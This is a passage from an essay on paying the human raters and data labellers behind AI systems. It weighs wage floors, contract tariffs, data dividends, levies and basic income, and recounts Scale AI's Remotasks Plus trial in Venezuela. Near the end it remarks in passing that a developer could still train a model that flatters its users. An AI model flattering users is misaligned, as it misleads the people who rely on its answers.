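Both countries do better if both raise the wage floor. But whatever Ghana does, Kenya's raters earn more in total if Kenya stays at $2, and the same is true for Ghana, so both are likely to stay there. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty is one way out, since each country can promise to raise its floor if the other does. Convention 193 is weak for this purpose because it only requires governments to consider a minimum wage for contractors.

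The result depends on how many jobs move. A country that raises its floor alone still increases its raters' total earnings if it keeps enough of the work:

share of jobs it must keep = old pay / new pay

If pay rises from $2 to $3, a country must keep two-thirds of its jobs for its raters' total earnings to stay the same. A country whose raters know a rare language might well keep more than that, and one whose raters label photographs probably wouldn't. Total earnings can also rise while some raters lose their work. If Kenya kept 700 of its 1,000 jobs, its raters would earn $2,100 between them instead of $2,000, but 300 people would have lost their jobs.

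The argument from local alternatives is a good reason not to close these jobs down. It is less useful for judging whether the pay is fair, because a job can be the best one available locally and still pay far less than the client could afford. Defenders of the housewife's position similarly argued that she was better off married than alone and penniless. The campaigners accepted that this was often true, but asked who had gained from her having so little choice.

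Under the Convention and the directive, what a platform owes a rater depends on where she works, so a developer can still save money by sending tasks to another country. If the developer itself owed every rater the same minimum wherever she lived, moving the work from Nairobi to Accra would save it much less, and AI judges would be its remaining cheaper option.

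## Ways to pay for the work

Cox and Federici left rates and payment systems to the Treasury. Anyone who wants to pay the people behind AI systems has to decide who pays, who receives the money and what it is for. The table compares five schemes, each of which takes up a different part of the housework argument.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | Part of the housework argument | Main weakness |
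|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly floor that counts waiting and training | Platform or vendor | Paid data workers | A wage covers only some of the hours people work | The platform can admit fewer people or undercount their hours |
| Living tariff in purchasing contracts | Developer, through the vendor's price | Workers on that developer's projects | Somebody bears the cost of keeping a worker fit | The developer has to agree to it and check it |
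| Payments for user data | Developer | Anyone who uses the product | An activity can be work even if it looks like leisure | Each share is tiny |
| Levy for health care and pensions | All developers | Present and former data workers | Employers still owe for work that is long finished | Few governments can both tax the developers and reach the workers |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Everybody | People who do unpaid work need money of their own | It costs far more and recognises nobody as a worker |

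### An hourly floor

An hourly floor sets a minimum for every hour on the job, including the hours that a piece rate leaves out. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier, for example, mostly doesn't pay for training and meetings. Counting all unpaid time, an Outlier language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States estimated earning less than $5.

Before anyone can set an hourly wage, someone has to decide which hours count. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) found a median wage of about $2 an hour from records of 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks. The figure depended on how the study treated time spent searching for tasks, doing tasks that clients rejected, and working on tasks that were started but never submitted. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying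 clients posted much more work, so a wage floor would mainly affect them.

A platform that pays by the task could meet a floor by adjusting its prices:

price per task = floor × time per task / share of hours spent on paid tasks

Suppose the pay floor is $3 an hour and a task takes two minutes. If workers spent all their time on paid tasks, the price would have to be 10 cents to meet the floor. Workers in the five-platform study that TIME reported spent only 73.2 per cent of their time on paid tasks, which would raise the price to 13.7 cents.

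Waiting time is harder to price, because a platform without a pay floor loses no money when too many people log on. For example, a hypothetical platform has 2,000 hours of tasks a week, and 1,000 people log on for ten hours each. Paying all of them $3 an hour would cost $30,000, or $15 per hour of finished work. Admitting only 250 people would cut the cost to $7,500, or $3.75 per finished hour. Those 250 would have steady work, but the other 750 would lose the two hours of work a week they used to get.

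### The trial in Venezuela

Scale AI has tried an hourly minimum wage, in what seems to be the only known trial on a platform of this kind. Its platform Remotasks ran a programme called Remotasks Plus in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that people joined by invitation and were promised more training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Scale presented the programme as help for Venezuelans in a historic crisis, and later offered it in other countries. It also wanted cheap workers for its most laborious projects, labelling laser scans for self-driving cars.

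The offer was attractive because other pay had collapsed. Miceli and Posada found that Venezuelan data workers earned between $15 and $60 a week, and about $20 on average, at a time when workers estimated the minimum wage at around $1 a month. According to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, platform work was the main source of income for three-quarters of the country's data workers.

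Remotasks later gave researchers its records of every participant's hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro found in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that the workforce grew steadily throughout 2020 and that many people who had done the work on the side made it their main source of income. A few contributors did most of the work, while the majority put in little time.

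That pattern makes it easier to judge Scale AI's claim, in *Scale and Remotasks*, that most of the platform's workers are part-time or supplementing another income. Suppose 20 people work 50 hours a week and 80 people work 5. Most of the workers are part-time, but the 20 full-time workers do 1,000 of the 1,400 hours. The company's description could be accurate and still leave out the people who depended on the platform most.

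Workers soon complained that the system undercounted their hours, which lowered their weekly pay. They also faced stricter standards and a greater risk of suspension. A few months into the programme, Remotasks stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. Posada and his co-researchers found the rules for bonuses, penalties and added hours unclear. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had removed him for speaking up about lower payments and heavier workloads. A Scale executive replied that the company investigates complaints and may revoke access for consistently poor work, fraud or spam.

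Scale cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, and participation fell. In April the company closed Remotasks Plus and moved everyone back to the standard platform, telling workers that the programme had been an experiment and was now over. Some had heard a rumour that Scale was punishing people who had abused the system. Neither account explains why Scale closed the programme at that point. Many workers say they never got their last payment, though the company says its records show nothing outstanding.

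The trial had no comparison group and took place during a pandemic and an economic collapse, so it can't show what an hourly floor does in general. A later analysis of the weekly records, with interviews of workers and managers, concluded that the surplus of applicants let the company hold wages down, and that hourly pay alone did not make the work less precarious. One reason is that Scale set the rate, counted the hours and could end the arrangement with a message. A legal floor would remove the power to end it, but workers would still need their own record of the hours.

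### A living tariff in the contract

A developer could instead make decent pay a condition of buying ratings. Its contract with the vendor would list wages as a separate item and require every worker's effective hourly pay to reach the living tariff. If the vendor paid less, workers could claim the difference from the developer.

This would put the cost on the company best able to bear it, as the prices in OpenAI's contract with Sama suggest.

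Vendors already make promises about pay, but a fair price per task does not ensure a fair wage unless workers are also promised enough tasks. Appen's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusts its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lives. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan engineer who moved to Colombia, once averaged $70 a week on Appen. As more people joined and tasks ran short, she earned only $6 to $8 in some weeks, too little to withdraw, though an occasional good task paid $300 in a few hours. To ensure a fair wage, a contract would have to guarantee pay for hours on call or a minimum number of paid hours.

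A tariff based on local living costs would also leave developers a reason to send work where those costs are lowest. It would encourage trade in accounts too. AlgorithmWatch found that owners of American and European accounts hire people in other countries to do the tasks and split the pay with them, so part of a tariff meant to cover one person's living costs would go to someone who did no rating.

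A single worldwide rate would remove both incentives, but a rate high enough for California would leave developers little reason to hire anyone in Nairobi. A lower rate, somewhat above Kenyan living costs, would protect Kenyan workers, but Californians would still need their own minimum wage. Any such rate would cover only what a household buys, so it would treat the cooking that Wilmar's mother-in-law did in Venezuela as free.

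### Paying users

Ptak meant "wages for Facebook" mainly as a provocation, but some economists and computer scientists have seriously proposed paying users. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued that technology companies treat user data as capital gathered by watching people, even though users helped create it. They thought this discourages users from supplying better data, concentrates the gains and makes people more afraid of automation.

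The five researchers attributed the lack of payment for data to monopsony, a market in which a few buyers can hold prices down. A small buyer has to pay the going rate, but a very large one can pay less, even though it then gets less or worse data than it would at a higher price. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, they called for more competition, for "data labor unions" that could strike and vouch for the quality of their members' data, and for some thought about a "minimum data wage".

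*Is Data Labor?* (Jonker, 2025), a later reply, separates whether producing data is work from how the law should treat it. Jonker compares two people playing the same video game. An investment analyst who plays to relax can't tell her family that she is too busy for dinner, but a professional player practising the same move can. On the ordinary view, work has a special claim on our time and takes effort that deserves pay, and most clicks meet neither condition.

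But Jonker thinks that labour law also exists to protect people with little bargaining power, and that users are in much the same position as workers. Nearly everyone online hands over data, no platform depends on any one user's data, and the terms let companies find new uses for the data later. He therefore supports treating data as labour in law, even if clicking isn't labour in the ordinary sense.

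He also disagrees with the monopsony explanation. Even if ten companies competed for a user, she would remain dispensable, because each would still have millions of others. If he is right, breaking up the large platforms would help users less than letting them bargain together. The latest version of the proposal, a 2026 article by Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent, also emphasises collective bargaining. According to Miller's summary in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, they call everyday online activity a "thin form of labor" and want data unions, data strikes and stronger rights to move data between services.

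Bargaining might win users more privacy or control, but each would receive little money. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If it divided $1 billion a year equally among them, each would get about 83 cents a year.

| Who shares $1 billion a year | Each person's share |
|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weekly users | 83 cents |
| 900,000 contractors, roughly the number noyb gives for Outlier | $1,111 |
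| 100,000 contractors | $10,000 |

The first share would hardly cover the cost of sending it. The last share is about five years' pay for the average woman in the Kenyan survey, so the same money does far more good if it goes to contractors. Nobody knows how many contractors there are, but even if there were 900,000, each would receive more than half a year of that woman's pay.

If a user spends one second a week on the feedback buttons, 83 cents for a year's clicks comes to about $58 an hour. A contractor who gets $10,000 for 2,000 hours earns $5 an hour. The user's share is small because she does very little work. Paying for clicks would also encourage people to automate them.

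The calculation leaves out the reason for paying contractors, which is that they did the work. If the only aim were to do the most good, the billion should go to the poorest people in the world, most of whom have never rated a chatbot's answer. Equal shares would therefore be wrong, because someone who rated answers for 2,000 hours should get more than someone who tried it for an afternoon. The calculation also treats the billion as fixed, although organised users might be able to increase it.

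### A levy for health care and pensions

A levy would collect money from every developer and spend it on data workers' health care and pensions, whichever vendor they worked for. Edwin Mwaura, whom WageIndicator interviewed in Kenya, has labelled data for eight years, mostly for outsourcing companies. Other employers don't value the experience, and he can't save or make plans. His association welcomes the three- and six-month contracts that the vendor CloudFactory now offers on new projects, but employers have little reason to fund a pension for someone on such a short contract. Six in ten of the Kenyan workers surveyed found the work mentally exhausting, and the effects may last longer than a contract.

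Even a low levy could matter a great deal to workers paid as little as Sama's were. A 5 per cent levy on the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay would have raised 62.5 cents an hour, or $1,200 over a year of 1,920 hours. That is almost a third of what a worker on $2 an hour would earn in the same year.

What is taxed matters as much as the rate. A levy on spending for human ratings would make AI judges even cheaper by comparison, and it would raise less money as developers replaced raters, just when former raters needed the fund. A levy on revenue would avoid both problems. It also fits the argument about finished work, since a developer keeps earning from a model after the people who helped train it have left.

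The obstacle to such a fund is political. The United States could collect the money from Californian companies, but Congress would have to spend it on Kenyans, who have no vote there. Kenya would willingly spend the money but could tax only the local vendors, which are sometimes as short of money as Sama. Convention 193 does not create such a fund. Any fund would also need to identify who did the work, because a rater using a rented account would otherwise build up a pension for the account's owner.

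Workers could at least run the fund themselves. Federici wanted women to organise their own nurseries and make the state pay, which she thought very different from handing their children over to the state. Similarly, the Data Labelers Association could choose the clinics and the developers could pay the bills. The moderators who met in Nairobi have already asked for clinicians independent of their employers.

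### Basic income

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every individual. Zelleke argues that the housework campaigners were in effect demanding one, although their slogan called for wages.

The payment is unconditional because the campaigners rejected any payment that depended on family status, on doing housework or on officials deciding which work was valuable. Cox and Federici credited the American welfare mothers who had demanded a guaranteed income. The payment is individual because a woman who is paid directly can leave a bad marriage, and because both men and women can then cut their paid hours to look after a home.

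The case for universality is less obvious, since a wage for housework sounds like pay for those who do it. Zelleke answers that the campaigners counted all women as housewives, including those with jobs. Claudia von Werlhof, a sociologist in one of the German groups, extended the idea to insecure workers in poorer countries, who also depend on more powerful people for their living. Zelleke concludes that the payment would have to cross national borders.

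This scheme would reach the most people of the five, including Wilmar's mother-in-law, the raters' children, the lace makers of Narsapur and every chatbot user. Zelleke's reading is convincing about the campaigners' wish to refuse work but fits less well with their wish for recognition. Prescod and Brown fought in Houston to have a payment called a wage, and nobody could tell from a cheque that goes to everybody that a particular woman has been working. Some feminists also fear that women would use the money to leave paid jobs and take on still more unpaid care.

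A guaranteed income could raise or lower data workers' pay. Someone who has one can turn down a platform that offers 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. She can also accept a dollar an hour, which would otherwise be too little to live on, as a rater who lives rent-free with her parents can. An income large enough to live on would probably push pay up, because people could refuse low-paid work for as long as they liked, but a small one might mostly subsidise the platforms.

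Paying everyone would also be very expensive. Shared among the world's eight billion people, $1 billion a year comes to about 12 cents each, so governments would have to tax many others besides AI developers. The case for the payment would then be a general argument about taxation, which may be a better argument, rather than one about what developers owe their raters.

### Does better pay give better feedback?

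Another argument for higher pay is that better-paid raters would give more careful feedback, which would make AI systems safer. If this is right, developers could raise pay out of self-interest.

In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people did more work for more money but did not do it better. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. But a quota, which pays for completing a set amount, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate.

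Bonuses for good work have had mixed results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses improved quality on some kinds of task. In the experiments in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the size from one task to the next affected both.

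Recent work has not overturned this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's readings of emissions tables. Those who could earn a bonus for accuracy made slightly more corrections, but the effect was "too small to be meaningful", and some of the extra corrections were wrong. People's attitudes to AI also affected how they treated its suggestions, and bonuses may not correct the errors that result.

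*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) looks more favourable to hourly pay. It followed two groups who wrote conversations for systems that answer questions from documents. The outside group was paid per conversation and the in-house group by the hour. Reviewers rejected some of the outside group's conversations, and 74 per cent of those had already triggered an automatic warning that the writer had not followed the instructions on complexity. But the reviewers were mostly in-house annotators, who may have preferred their own work, and the two groups also differed in size and in the feedback they received. The researchers say the study was not controlled.

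Theory helps to explain why a higher basic rate might do so little. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that can't see how hard a rater is trying. It hides some questions with near-certain answers among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them. In a simplified version, a rater will take care if:

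(chance of passing when careful − chance of passing when careless) × bonus > cost of taking care

Suppose a rater passes 90 per cent of the time when careful and 50 per cent when careless, and she values the extra half-hour that care takes at $1. The bonus for passing must exceed $2.50 to make care worthwhile. Raising her basic pay from $2 to $4 a batch does not change this, because she gets it either way. Higher basic pay would matter if she feared losing a good job, or if it kept experienced raters from leaving.

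Their experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific tested the hidden questions but not the pay. Annotators who got them all right were also more accurate on the rest, and the questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The method is less suited to feedback on matters of taste, where few questions have a certain answer. The researchers also used a reward model to help choose the hidden questions, so a bonus based on them would pay people partly for agreeing with an existing AI system.

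Spending more on each judgment can improve it if the money buys time and tools, as the Skywork AI experiment showed. A rater on a piece rate loses money whenever she stops to look something up. Paying her by the hour removes that penalty, even if the hourly rate stays the same. On Remotasks Plus, though, the hourly system rewarded time more than quality, and bonuses were only weakly tied to performance.

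None of these studies tests whether higher pay leads to a safer model. It is also doubtful that more careful rating would make a model safer, because even careful people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A developer could therefore pay its raters generously and still train a model that flatters its users.

This makes quality a poor reason for a pay rise. If a vendor doubles its raters' pay because it expects better ratings, and finds no improvement six months later, then by its own reasoning it should cut their pay again. It should also stop paying raters once AI judges do the job as well. If the vendor instead doubled their pay because $2 an hour didn't cover the hours they worked or the cost of living, the same result would give it no reason to reverse the rise, since the raters still worked those hours. Likewise, the case for wages for housework never depended on showing that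 pay would improve the housework.

A company can agree with the fairness argument and still do nothing. Self-interest may persuade a developer to pay for training, tools and enough time to check an answer, because these plausibly improve the ratings, but the hourly rate needs a law, a contract or a union behind it.
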